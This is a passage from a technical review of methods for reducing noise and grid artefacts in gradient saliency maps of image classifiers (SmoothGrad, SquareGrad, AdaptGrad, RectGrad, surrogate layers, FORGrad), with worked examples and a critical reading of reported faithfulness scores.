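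This slow improvement is typical of random sampling. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that SmoothGrad's error with n copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 50 to 100 copies therefore removes only about 29% of the sampling error. A map that barely changes between 50 and 100 copies may still differ noticeably from the true average.

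### Combining it with a spatial filter

For an image x, a wave in the function has the form sin(w·x), where w contains one weight per pixel. Its gradient is w·cos(w·x), so the weights form the pattern that appears in the map. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s multiplies this pattern by e^(−s²‖w‖²/2), which depends only on the length of w. Rearranging the weights can turn a smooth pattern into a grainy one without changing that length, so averaging weakens both patterns equally. A spatial filter weakens a pattern by a factor that depends only on how the weights are arranged.

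With four pixels, s = 0.1 and a spatial filter that removes alternating patterns, these are the shares of the gradient that remain:

| Weights w | After averaging | After the spatial filter | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.03% | 100% | 0.03% |
| 20, −20, 20, −20 | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |

Combining noise averaging with low-pass filtering keeps only patterns that are smooth across the picture and come from slow variation in the model's output as the input changes. The resulting map describes how a blurred version of the model responds to smooth changes in the picture, rather than how the original network responds to individual pixels.

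Averaging reduces visible grain even though it ignores how a pattern is arranged, partly because high spatial frequency and high function frequency often occur together in practice. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour found that the network was more likely to respond at high function frequency to spatially fine features.

Averaging can also spread out the peaks from max-pooling. If the four values in a 2×2 window are nearly equal, each is the largest in about a quarter of the noisy copies, and the averaged gradient looks much like that of average-pooling. But averaging doesn't remove the grid from a strided convolution. In the 2×2 kernel example, the gradient is the same for every image, so SmoothGrad returns the same grid however many copies it uses. Removing the grid requires a spatial filter or a different network.

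A spatial filter can also remove sampling error. If the errors at different pixels were independent, a cut-off of 10 would reduce them as much as using about 114 times as many copies. This may partly explain why filtering the gradient raised SmoothGrad's F, and it suggests that a filtered SmoothGrad map needs fewer copies. The signed map is the same whether the gradients are filtered before or after averaging, so it's enough to filter the average once.

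*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared SmoothGrad with a simple Gaussian blur of the finished map. The GridPG test arranges pictures of different classes in a grid and measures how much of a class's map falls on the right picture. The blur gave significantly better results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, except for Gradient×Input on ResNet18, and it required far less computation. On another test, DiFull, the blur lowered the scores somewhat because it spread attribution into neighbouring cells. Both tests measure which picture the attribution falls on, so they provide little evidence about detail within a picture.

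### What squaring changes

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour give two good reasons for squaring the noisy gradients before averaging, as SquareGrad does. The first is that positive and negative gradients can cancel even when a pixel affects the class score. Suppose the score is highest at the pixel's current brightness and falls equally if the pixel gets lighter or darker, as in f(t) = −t², where t is the change in brightness. The gradient is −2t, so its average is zero under symmetric noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average of its square is 4s², which shows that the pixel has an effect.

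The sign of an averaged gradient can depend on the noise level. In some SmoothGrad maps for ResNet50, some pixels change sign when the noise level changes. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that a pixel counts against the class.

Their frequency formula for squared gradients is less convincing. It says that SquareGrad weights the power of each wave in proportion to

ω² · e^(−8π²s²ω²),

with ω in cycles, so that it would be a band-pass filter like SmoothGrad. But the derivation equates an average of squares with the total power of a blurred gradient. These differ because blurring a gradient first lets its fluctuations cancel, while squaring first makes every value positive.

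In the two-wave example with s = 0.1, the squared gradient averages about 13 over x, and the ripple accounts for 12.5 of it. Given enough copies, SmoothGrad removes the ripple almost completely. SquareGrad keeps the ripple, which makes up most of its score, so squaring measures how strongly the output fluctuates near the picture instead of removing the fluctuations.

SquareGrad maps can still look clean because they need fewer copies to converge. In this example, averaging 50 copies leaves a sampling error of about 10% of the score for SquareGrad and half the strength of the slow wave for SmoothGrad.

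### The noise level changes the explanation

A different noise level can reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose that two pixels contribute waves of equal strength to the output, one with ω = 5 and the other with ω = 20. These are their strengths in a SmoothGrad map:

| Noise level s | Pixel with ω = 5 | Pixel with ω = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
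| 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.007 |

The order changes at s ≈ 0.086. Both answers are right, because the two maps describe models with different amounts of blur. Reading either map as simply "the important pixels" is a mistake, and so is adjusting s until the map matches what one expected. *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) argues that an explanation should be reproducible and should not depend on arbitrary settings such as s.

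Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove a similar reversal for SquareGrad, but their proof relies on the inexact formula. With squared gradients, the two pixels in the table would keep their order at every noise level. Their ResNet50 maps still change a lot with the noise level, so something else must contribute. Possibly, stronger noise produces images on which the network behaves differently.

They also scored the inconsistency for 1,000 ImageNet images, as one minus the average cosine similarity between the map without noise and the maps with noise. This score had no clear correlation with how uncertain the network was about the class, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable map.

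### A standard noise level, and SpectralLens

Their first remedy is a rule for choosing s. It selects the noise level whose frequency band best matches the network's own spectrum, measured by cosine similarity. In practice this takes a few steps:

1. Compute SquareGrad maps at several noise levels, fading the picture as the noise increases so that the overall scale of the input stays about the same.
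2. Add up the scores in each map to get a total A(s).
3. Choose the s that maximises s^(5/2) · A(s).

The rule makes the choice of noise level reproducible and can set a separate level for each dataset, picture or pixel. The argument that this choice is optimal depends on the same formula as before. In the two-wave example, A(s) stays near 13 as the noise grows, so s^(5/2) · A(s) never reaches a maximum. For a real network, the product can reach a maximum only if A(s) eventually falls faster than s^(−5/2), probably because heavy noise destroys the picture. The chosen noise level may therefore depend as much on how much noise the network can tolerate as on which frequencies it uses.

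SpectralLens averages SquareGrad maps over noise levels drawn uniformly from 0 to a maximum, instead of using a single level. To set the maximum, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour tracked the entropy of ResNet50's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. On ImageNet, entropy eventually fell as noise increased, although they had expected it to keep rising. This meant that the network grew more confident about badly degraded images. They set the maximum just below the noise level at which entropy began to fall. SpectralLens still depends on this maximum and on weighting all levels equally.

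A companion map, ArgLens, records the noise level at which each pixel's SquareGrad score peaks. In the paper's examples, an animal's nose or eye peaked at a higher noise level than the rest of its head. The paper suggests that those features are more stable for the network. The sampling used about 256 noisy copies per image on average, roughly five times the usual number for SmoothGrad.

They tested the methods by deleting and inserting single pixels. These are the deletion scores on ImageNet (lower is better):

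| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SquareGrad, usual noise level | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SquareGrad, noise level from the rule | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

The uncertainties are between 0.007 and 0.011. On the ViT, both remedies clearly improve on SquareGrad at its usual noise level. On ResNet50, the rule makes the deletion score worse and SpectralLens doesn't improve it. The evidence that either remedy makes maps more consistent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them more faithful.

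Squaring made a much larger difference to insertion. On the ViT, the insertion score rose from 0.230 for SmoothGrad to 0.375 for SquareGrad, and to 0.412 with the rule. But this comparison changes both the averaging and the treatment of sign. For the unsquared methods, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour ranked pixels by the negative of the signed gradient, which put strong derivatives of opposite sign at opposite ends of the ranking. Squaring puts both near the top. Ranking by the absolute value of the SmoothGrad average would do the same, so comparing that ranking with SquareGrad would show how much squaring before averaging adds.

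### Keeping the noisy pixels in range

Noise can also push pixel values beyond black or white, outside the range of any real picture. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 50 noisy copies of each and a noise level of 20%. About 12.6% of the noisy pixel values were out of range, and every picture was affected. The paper attributes much of the grain that SmoothGrad leaves behind to these values.

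Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, based on the distance dᵢ from its value to the nearer end of the range. At their recommended setting, the noise level is sᵢ = dᵢ/2.24. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it compares with SmoothGrad as follows:

| Pixel value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad noise level | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share out of range | 50% | 31% | 11% | 1.2% |
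| AdaptGrad noise level | 0 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Share out of range | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The published version of *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also connects the extra noise in SmoothGrad maps to out-of-range samples. The 2024 experiments support the method mainly through sparseness, a measure of how concentrated a map is. On ResNet50, sparseness was 0.563 for the plain gradient, 0.554 for SmoothGrad and 0.566 for AdaptGrad. These differences are small, and a concentrated map isn't necessarily a faithful one. Sampling error could also explain some of the grain that remains after averaging 50 or 100 copies.

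AdaptGrad adds about five times as much noise to mid-grey pixels as to pixels close to black or white, so the amount of blur varies across the picture. It also varies between pictures, so AdaptGrad's maps, unlike SmoothGrad's, generally do not all describe the same blurred model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may keep more of the original gradient's noise, and that its confidence setting is still chosen empirically.

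*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* suggests that, in networks with attention layers, input noise can move features within the map as well as change their strength. Limiting the noise to valid pixel values doesn't prevent this. If a peak falls on one pixel in half of the copies and on its neighbour in the rest, the average has two peaks of half the height. SmoothGrad then also blurs the map across pixels, by an amount the user didn't choose.

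## Changing the network or its backward pass

Filters and noise averaging clean up gradients that the network has already produced. Several other methods try to prevent the grain. Some change the backward pass, which carries the gradient from the output to the input, without affecting the network's predictions. Others change the network itself, as Muzellec and colleagues did when they substituted average-pooling. The drawback of both approaches is that they no longer compute the original network's gradient, although a changed network's gradient is exact for that new network.

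### Three ways to even out a strided convolution

Herdt and colleagues tested three methods for removing the checkerboard that strided convolutions put into the gradient.

The simplest change is a backward hook, code that runs when the gradient passes back through a strided convolution. It makes four copies of the gradient, shifts them by 0 or 1 position along each axis, and passes on their average. In the 2×2 kernel example, this works like averaging over shifted pictures. Every position receives 0.5, so the grid disappears.

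This average is a small low-pass filter. Along a row, it removes a wave that alternates at every position and keeps 71% of a wave of half that frequency. Unlike FORGrad, it acts in the layer where the grid arises. A grid that is coarse at the input still alternates at every position in that layer, so averaging neighbours removes it without blurring the finer detail that the gradient gains as it passes back through the earlier layers.

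The hook doesn't change the predictions or which units are active. But the map describes the response of a network whose strided convolutions treat all positions evenly, which the original's do not. In the kernel example, slightly raising a pixel with derivative −1 lowers the output, but the hooked map gives that pixel a score of +0.5.

The forward hook applies the same averaging to the forward pass. It runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the results. This changes the predictions, so Herdt and colleagues could compare them with those of the original network. The resulting gradient is exact for the modified network, but that network was not itself trained.

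The third method is to train a bilinear surrogate. Herdt and colleagues replaced each strided convolution with two stride-1 3×3 convolutions, with bilinear downsampling between them. They trained the new layers for ten epochs to reproduce the original convolution's output, and kept the rest of the network frozen. They trained each replacement separately on inputs from the original network, and used the replacements together only in the evaluation.

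All three methods leave the first strided convolution unchanged, because Herdt and colleagues wanted maps for deeper layers. These are the accuracies on the ImageNet validation set, in percent:

| Network | Original | Surrogate | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29 | 73.12 | 53.25 |
| ResNet50 | 76.15 | 76.05 | 73.00 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.89 | 57.86 | 56.10 |

The surrogate lowers accuracy by at most 0.17 points, while the forward hook lowers ResNet34's by about 20. Two networks with the same accuracy can still classify individual images differently, so Herdt and colleagues also summed the absolute changes in the class probabilities. This sum, which can range from 0 to 2, averaged 0.09 for ResNet50 with the surrogate and 0.39 with the forward hook.

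The surrogate therefore behaves much like the original, but the two networks can still base similar predictions on different pixels. The surrogate's map explains the surrogate and is only indirect evidence about the original.

### Smoother maps with mixed faithfulness scores

All three methods made the maps smoother. Averaged over four classifiers and their layers, total variation was lower than the plain gradient's by 12.6% with the surrogate, 19.5% with the backward hook and 21.8% with the forward hook.

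To test faithfulness, Herdt and colleagues used DeepLIFT, among other methods. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, here plain grey, and passes those differences back instead of derivatives. These are the changes in its scores relative to the original network, averaged over the ImageNet networks and their hidden layers:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
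|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Backward hook | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward hook | −7.02% | +44.2% |

The surrogate and the backward hook slightly improve insertion but make deletion worse. The percentages overstate the loss on deletion, because deletion scores are much smaller than insertion scores. If the original scored 0.65 on insertion and 0.06 on deletion, the surrogate's changes would be +0.014 and +0.007, and F would rise slightly. The forward hook is clearly worse on both metrics.

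Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network's strides give some pixels more weight than others, so it may rely on fewer pixels. Deleting those pixels would make its output fall quickly. The surrogate relies on pixels more evenly, so its output falls more slowly. If this is right, the grid in the original's gradient partly reflects how that network works, and a smooth map hides it.

This explanation assumes that each map was scored on the network that produced it. One could test how well a surrogate's map explains the original network by deleting the map's top-ranked pixels from images shown to the original.

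### Maps from hidden layers

Herdt and colleagues see these methods as mainly useful for hidden layers. A map for the input is detailed but noisy, while a map for the last convolutional layer, like Grad-CAM's, is smooth but coarse. A map for a layer in between could be both detailed and smooth, but in the original networks a strong checkerboard pattern makes such maps hard to read.

On ResNet50, DeepLIFT achieved the best insertion score, 0.706, on the surrogate at a fairly deep layer, and the best deletion score, 0.044, on the original network at an early layer. Grad-CAM scored 0.684 for insertion and 0.147 for deletion. The DeepLIFT scores are the best from many combinations of layer and method, so they slightly overstate its performance. The best layer also differed between the two metrics, so the scores don't identify one layer to use.

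A network that marks tumours in images of stained tissue illustrates the benefit. Its last-layer map covered the whole tumour, so it added no information to the prediction. With the surrogate, the map for an early layer highlighted individual cell nuclei, and those for the next layers highlighted structures formed by groups of cells. A pathologist could use this to check what kind of cell the network responds to.

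Hidden-layer maps have lower resolution than the image, so they must be enlarged before being overlaid on it. Overlaying them assumes that the activity at each position depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. This assumption is less reliable in deeper layers, where each unit receives input from a larger part of the image.

Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the backward hook first, because it needs no training, and building a surrogate only if the hidden-layer maps prove useful. None of the three methods deals with max-pooling, so they would not help with VGG16.

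### Rectified Gradient

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, trace the noise to irrelevant features in the forward pass. Any feature that activates a ReLU unit passes to the next layer, even if it doesn't help identify the class, and the gradient flows back through the same unit. Small gradients on irrelevant features can grow as the backward pass multiplies them layer by layer.

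They supported this with 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images in which they had marked the object. Blanking out hidden activations on the object reduced the network's preference for the right class more than blanking out those on the background. Yet the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features, though Kim and colleagues judged this by eye and left measuring it to later work.

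In another experiment, they trained a network on images whose upper left corner always contained the same 10×10 patch of random values. The patch carried no information about the class, but the gradient there was not zero. They concluded that gradient maps can be misleading.

That conclusion is too strong. Because the patch never varied, training did nothing to make the network insensitive to changes in it. Changing the patch might well change the output, in which case the nonzero gradient is correct. The experiment does show that a network can be sensitive to pixels that are useless for the task. But the diagnosis explains only why the background receives scores, not why scores jump from one pixel to the next.

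Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, blocks the gradient at units that contribute little. Let a be a unit's activation and R the gradient that arrives at it from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes R back if a > 0. RectGrad passes it back only if

a · R > τ,

where the threshold τ is a percentile of a · R in that layer, usually the 98th. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and keeps only positive results.

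Kim and colleagues illustrate the choice of rule with four units whose activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Arriving gradient R | 1 | 10 | −100 | 1000 |
| Contribution a · R | 3 | 20 | −100 | 0 |
| Passed back by ordinary backpropagation | 1 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Passed back by guided backpropagation | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed back by RectGrad, top unit only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

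Unit 3 has by far the largest effect on the output, but RectGrad discards it because the effect is negative. The method keeps only evidence in favour of a class. With τ = 0, it gives the same result as guided backpropagation multiplied by the image, with negative scores removed.

The percentile also affects what the map shows. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 highlighted the butterfly along with nearby flowers and grass, and percentiles above 95 highlighted the spots on its wings. The user therefore has to choose the percentile, as with FORGrad's cut-off.

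In tests on CIFAR-10, RectGrad maps had less total variation and put less attribution on the background than the maps of six other methods. Kim and colleagues also used two tests that involve retraining. In ROAR, they overwrote the pixels with the highest scores, trained a new network on the damaged pictures, and measured its accuracy. In KAR, they overwrote the pixels with the lowest scores instead. They summarised each test as an area, and lower is better for both:

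| Method | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Saliency | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

RectGrad did best on both ROAR and KAR. On ROAR, however, Gradient×Input achieved most of RectGrad's improvement over Saliency, so multiplying by the image may matter more than RectGrad's threshold. The KAR result is better evidence for RectGrad because its lead is much larger.

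### Maps that ignore the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested whether the maps from RectGrad and other modified backward passes depend on the whole network. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, and they randomised the network's weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. A faithful map should change in both tests. The maps from RectGrad, guided backpropagation and most of the other methods did not depend on the later layers' weights. Of the methods they classed as modified backward passes, only DeepLIFT passed.

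This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' claim that RectGrad depends on the class. They altered pictures very slightly to make the network predict a different class, and the RectGrad maps changed. But altering the picture also changes which units are active, which can by itself change the map. Keeping the picture fixed and changing only the class is a cleaner test.

Part of the explanation is geometric. A ReLU unit is active only if its weights point roughly in the direction of the input. Suppose a picture has two pixels with values (1, 0), and four active units have the weights (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, −1). The signals arriving from the output are +2, −1, +1 and −1 for one class, and have the opposite signs for a competing class.

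| Backward pass | First class | Competing class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Positive signals only | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |

The ordinary gradient reverses when the class changes. Once the negative signals are removed, the maps for both classes point mostly towards (1, 0), which is the input image. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that, for a random network with one large hidden layer, such a map is approximately a copy of the input. They also give conditions under which the effect builds up over several layers, and their analysis includes RectGrad.

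Zheng and colleagues partly defend these methods, arguing that the maps show which information from the picture the network uses, instead of scoring its pixels. In a trained VGG16, for example, the maps lost background leaves and branches but kept the edges of a bird. The maps also changed when the researchers set most of the weights in the later layers to zero instead of randomising them, so they are sensitive to at least some changes.

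A network with random weights also produces a recognisable picture, so sharp outlines in a RectGrad map are poor evidence that the trained network relies on them. Sarpong and Commey still list failure on tests with random weights as the typical fault of modified backward passes, and give guided backpropagation as their example.

The backward hook also changes the backward pass, but it probably avoids this problem because it averages signals without discarding the negative ones. Herdt and colleagues randomised a ResNet34 from the output backwards and found that the insertion and deletion scores of their maps generally got worse as they randomised more layers. On deletion, maps from a fully randomised network still scored slightly better than random noise, which suggests that the architecture accounts for a little of the score.

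### Training with a smoothed ReLU

Mehrpanah and colleagues change the activation function before training. They replace ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with

SoftPlus(x; β) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)).

The parameter β controls how sharply the function bends, and as β grows, SoftPlus approaches ReLU. A unit multiplies the gradient passing back through it by the slope of its activation function:

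| Input to the unit | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SoftPlus, β = 5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SoftPlus, β = 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

At β = 0.9, units no longer switch on and off abruptly, so small changes in the picture change the gradient more gradually.

The theoretical case for this change is Lemma 1, which concerns two networks trained on the same data, one with ReLU and one with a Gaussian-smoothed ReLU. SoftPlus approximates the smoothed ReLU. According to the lemma, the ReLU network's power falls off more slowly at high function frequencies. Theorem 1 links function frequency to spatial frequency, which implies that the smoothed network should have smoother gradient maps.

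The proof again replaces each network with a kernel machine. The kernel compares two pictures through the inputs they give to a random unit, which have variance s² and correlation c. For ReLU, the kernel has a sharp point at c = 1, where the two pictures match. Smoothing the activation function has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance v to each input, which lowers the correlation to

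c · s²/(s² + v).

If v = s², the correlation can't exceed 0.5, so the kernel never reaches its sharp point. (The printed proof adds the Gaussian's precision, 1/v, to the variance instead of v, which must be a mistake because it would reverse the conclusion.) The lemma depends on how well kernel machines describe trained networks, which is uncertain, so the experiments matter more.

On Imagenette, the expected frequency of the plain gradient was 0.390 (×10⁻⁴) for the ReLU network and 0.202 for the SoftPlus network with β = 0.9. The SoftPlus network's plain gradient was smoother than even the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, which had an expected frequency of 0.286. SmoothGrad also had less high-frequency content to remove from the SoftPlus network's gradient, and its explanation gap was 0.005, compared with 0.104 for the ReLU network.

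The fall by half may be larger than usual. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained ten networks for each value of β, and their plot for standard-size Imagenette images shows EF falling by no more than about a third. EF also fell on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and smaller Imagenette images.

The plain gradient of the SoftPlus network has no explanation gap when it is used to explain that network. It would be a poor explanation of a ReLU network already in use, because the change in EF measured against the ReLU network's gradient would be 0.390 − 0.202 = 0.188, almost twice the gap of SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The method is useful to someone who hasn't yet trained a network and is willing to deploy one with SoftPlus.

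That choice reduces accuracy. ReLU networks learn faster, so in their main experiments Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once a network reached a set validation accuracy, which was only 60% for Imagenette. When they removed this limit and trained for about 200 epochs, networks with a lower β were less accurate. They expected this, because a smoother network is less able to learn from high-frequency information. The effect of β on the maps was also less clear in these longer runs, so it is uncertain how much smoother a fully trained network's maps would be.

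Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, also gives cleaner gradients, according to earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite. But the loss of accuracy can be much larger. The adversarially trained ResNet50 that Herdt and colleagues used was about 18 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Retraining needed | Model explained | Cost | Evidence |
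|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward hook | None | The original, with its strided convolutions evened out | Very little computing time | Smoother maps; insertion about the same, deletion worse |
| Forward hook | None | An altered network | 2 to 20 points of accuracy | Smoothest of the three; both scores worse |
| Bilinear surrogate | New layers only | The surrogate, which predicts much like the original | Training data, and up to 0.17 points of accuracy | Smoother maps; insertion slightly better, deletion worse |
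| RectGrad | None | The original's early layers, with little influence from later ones | A threshold to choose | Best ROAR and KAR scores on CIFAR-10; fails the tests of Sixt and colleagues |
| SoftPlus network | Whole network | The SoftPlus network, exactly | Some accuracy | Lower EF on several small datasets |

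## What the faithfulness scores show before and after filtering

FORGrad doesn't change the network, so Muzellec and colleagues could use the same network to score maps before and after filtering. They did this for seven white-box methods on ResNet50V2, ConvNeXt and a ViT, all trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they also scored Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and four black-box methods.

Each score is an average over 1,280 validation images that were not used to choose the cut-off. The comparison still favours FORGrad in one respect, because the search for the cut-off maximises F, which is also the main score in the evaluation.

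### F on the three networks

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
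| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.03 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.33 | 0.02 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| HSIC | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sobol | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

(The arrows run from the unfiltered to the filtered score. Grad-CAM needs convolutional feature maps, so it has no score on the ViT. A second copy of the ResNet50 results in the paper's appendix differs slightly, with 0.27 for filtered Saliency, 0.34 for filtered guided backpropagation and 0.17 for Occlusion.)

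Filtering raised F in 15 of the 21 comparisons, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in three. The average gain was 0.057 on ResNet50, 0.046 on ConvNeXt and 0.019 on the ViT. Muzellec and colleagues therefore overstate the result, especially for the ViT, when they write in their abstract that FORGrad "consistently enhances" white-box methods.

Two of the three falls are only 0.01. The other score, for Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt, drops by more than a third, which is hard to explain. The search includes no filtering as an option, so the chosen cut-off can't do worse than the raw gradient on the images used for tuning. Muzellec and colleagues also say that filtering never reduces F in their tuning curves. With 1,280 images in each set, it would be surprising if a benefit turned into a loss on fresh images, so there may be an error in the table or some other difference between the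 two runs. The loss matters because Integrated Gradients was the only white-box method close to RISE and Sobol on ConvNeXt before filtering.

The other gains on ConvNeXt start from scores around zero, which means that restoring the highest-scoring pixels first gives no higher average output than deleting them first. After filtering, six of the seven methods score only between 0.05 and 0.07, still below HSIC, Sobol and RISE.

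Guided backpropagation should pass back the plain gradient on ConvNeXt and the ViT, because both networks use GELU instead of ReLU. It is therefore not a separate test from Saliency on these networks. After filtering, the two methods' scores match to every printed digit. Before filtering, they differ by up to 0.04, perhaps because the methods treat the gradient's sign differently.

### How close the white-box methods come

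On ResNet50, RISE is still the best method after filtering. Filtered SmoothGrad comes second with 0.37, ahead of Sobol and HSIC, and runs in about a tenth of the time they take. But VarGrad and SquareGrad were already ahead of Sobol and HSIC without filtering, so white-box methods were competitive with most black-box methods on this score before FORGrad.

Saliency would save the most time, since it takes less than a second for 100 images. Filtering raises its score by 0.10 to 0.28, closing part of the 0.23 gap between Saliency and RISE. That is still a bit below Grad-CAM, which takes about five seconds. Filtered guided backpropagation offers a better trade-off between score and time on this network, scoring 0.35 in about seven seconds.

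On the ViT, filtered Integrated Gradients has the highest score of all (0.21), but it was only 0.01 behind HSIC to begin with.

It is hard to tell which small differences are real. For ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues report standard deviations of F between 0.01 and 0.07, which they describe as the spread between individual images. If so, an average over 1,280 images is accurate to about 0.002 or better, and even a difference of 0.01 is probably real. But a spread that narrow would be odd, since F depends on how confident the network is about each image. The standard deviations may instead measure the spread between batches of images, in which case a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance.

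### μFidelity and stability

FORGrad did not always improve μFidelity, although Muzellec and colleagues claim in their conference slides that it "Improves the score on all other metrics". On ResNet50, μFidelity fell for four methods, stayed the same for two and rose for one, and no change was larger than 0.02. On the ViT, no change was larger than 0.01. On ConvNeXt, most methods had small gains, and VarGrad had a large one, from 0.21 to 0.35.

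The claims in the paper are more cautious than those in the slides. Muzellec and colleagues say in the paper that μFidelity varies little, and they attribute this to a bias in the metric towards fine-grained maps. They had also tuned the cut-off for F, and the best cut-off for F may not be the best for μFidelity. For every network and method, they found at least one cut-off that raised μFidelity above its unfiltered value. This is weak evidence, because the best of many cut-offs will often beat the unfiltered map by chance.

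The stability score, where lower is better, improved for all seven methods on ConvNeXt and for four on each of the other networks. On ResNet50, Saliency improved from 0.67 to 0.53, while Integrated Gradients got slightly worse, from 0.72 to 0.76. Some improvement is automatic because a low-pass filter only removes part of the difference between two gradients, so the filtered gradients can't be further apart than the originals unless a later step rescales them. A lower score may therefore reflect this effect more than any change in how reliable the explanation is.

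### The gain is in insertion

F combines insertion and deletion, so a higher F could come from either. Muzellec and colleagues report the two separately for ResNet50, in a check where they replaced missing pixels with uniform random noise instead of zeros:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.27 → 0.37 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.28 |
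| Guided backpropagation | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.28 → 0.32 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.18 → 0.21 |
| VarGrad | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.20 |
| SquareGrad | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.17 → 0.20 |

Two of these F values, recalculated as insertion minus deletion, differ from the printed ones. For filtered Gradient×Input, Muzellec and colleagues print 0.35, which is impossible because F can't exceed the insertion score of 0.33. The correct value is 0.22, so filtering raises F by 0.07, not 0.20. For unfiltered Saliency they print 0.17, but 0.27 − 0.08 is 0.19, and rounding can account for only half the discrepancy.

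Filtering raised the insertion score by 0.054 on average. The deletion score got worse by 0.01 on average and improved only for Integrated Gradients. The whole gain in F therefore comes from insertion.

One reason may be that deletion scores have little room to improve, since saliency already scored 0.08 and no map can score below zero. The arrangement of the pixels also affects the two tests differently. Insertion starts from a blank or noisy image, where the network can probably recognise a connected patch of an animal's face more easily than the same number of pixels scattered over its body. In deletion, removing scattered pixels can damage the whole animal at once. If so, filtering improves insertion scores partly by grouping the pixels, even where it doesn't identify more important ones.

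### What replaces a missing pixel

Muzellec and colleagues conclude from the noise test that the scores change but FORGrad's effectiveness does not. F rises for all seven methods in this test, but the size of the change depends on what replaces the missing pixels. SmoothGrad gained 0.14 with zeros and only 0.03 with noise, while VarGrad lost 0.01 with zeros and gained 0.04 with noise.

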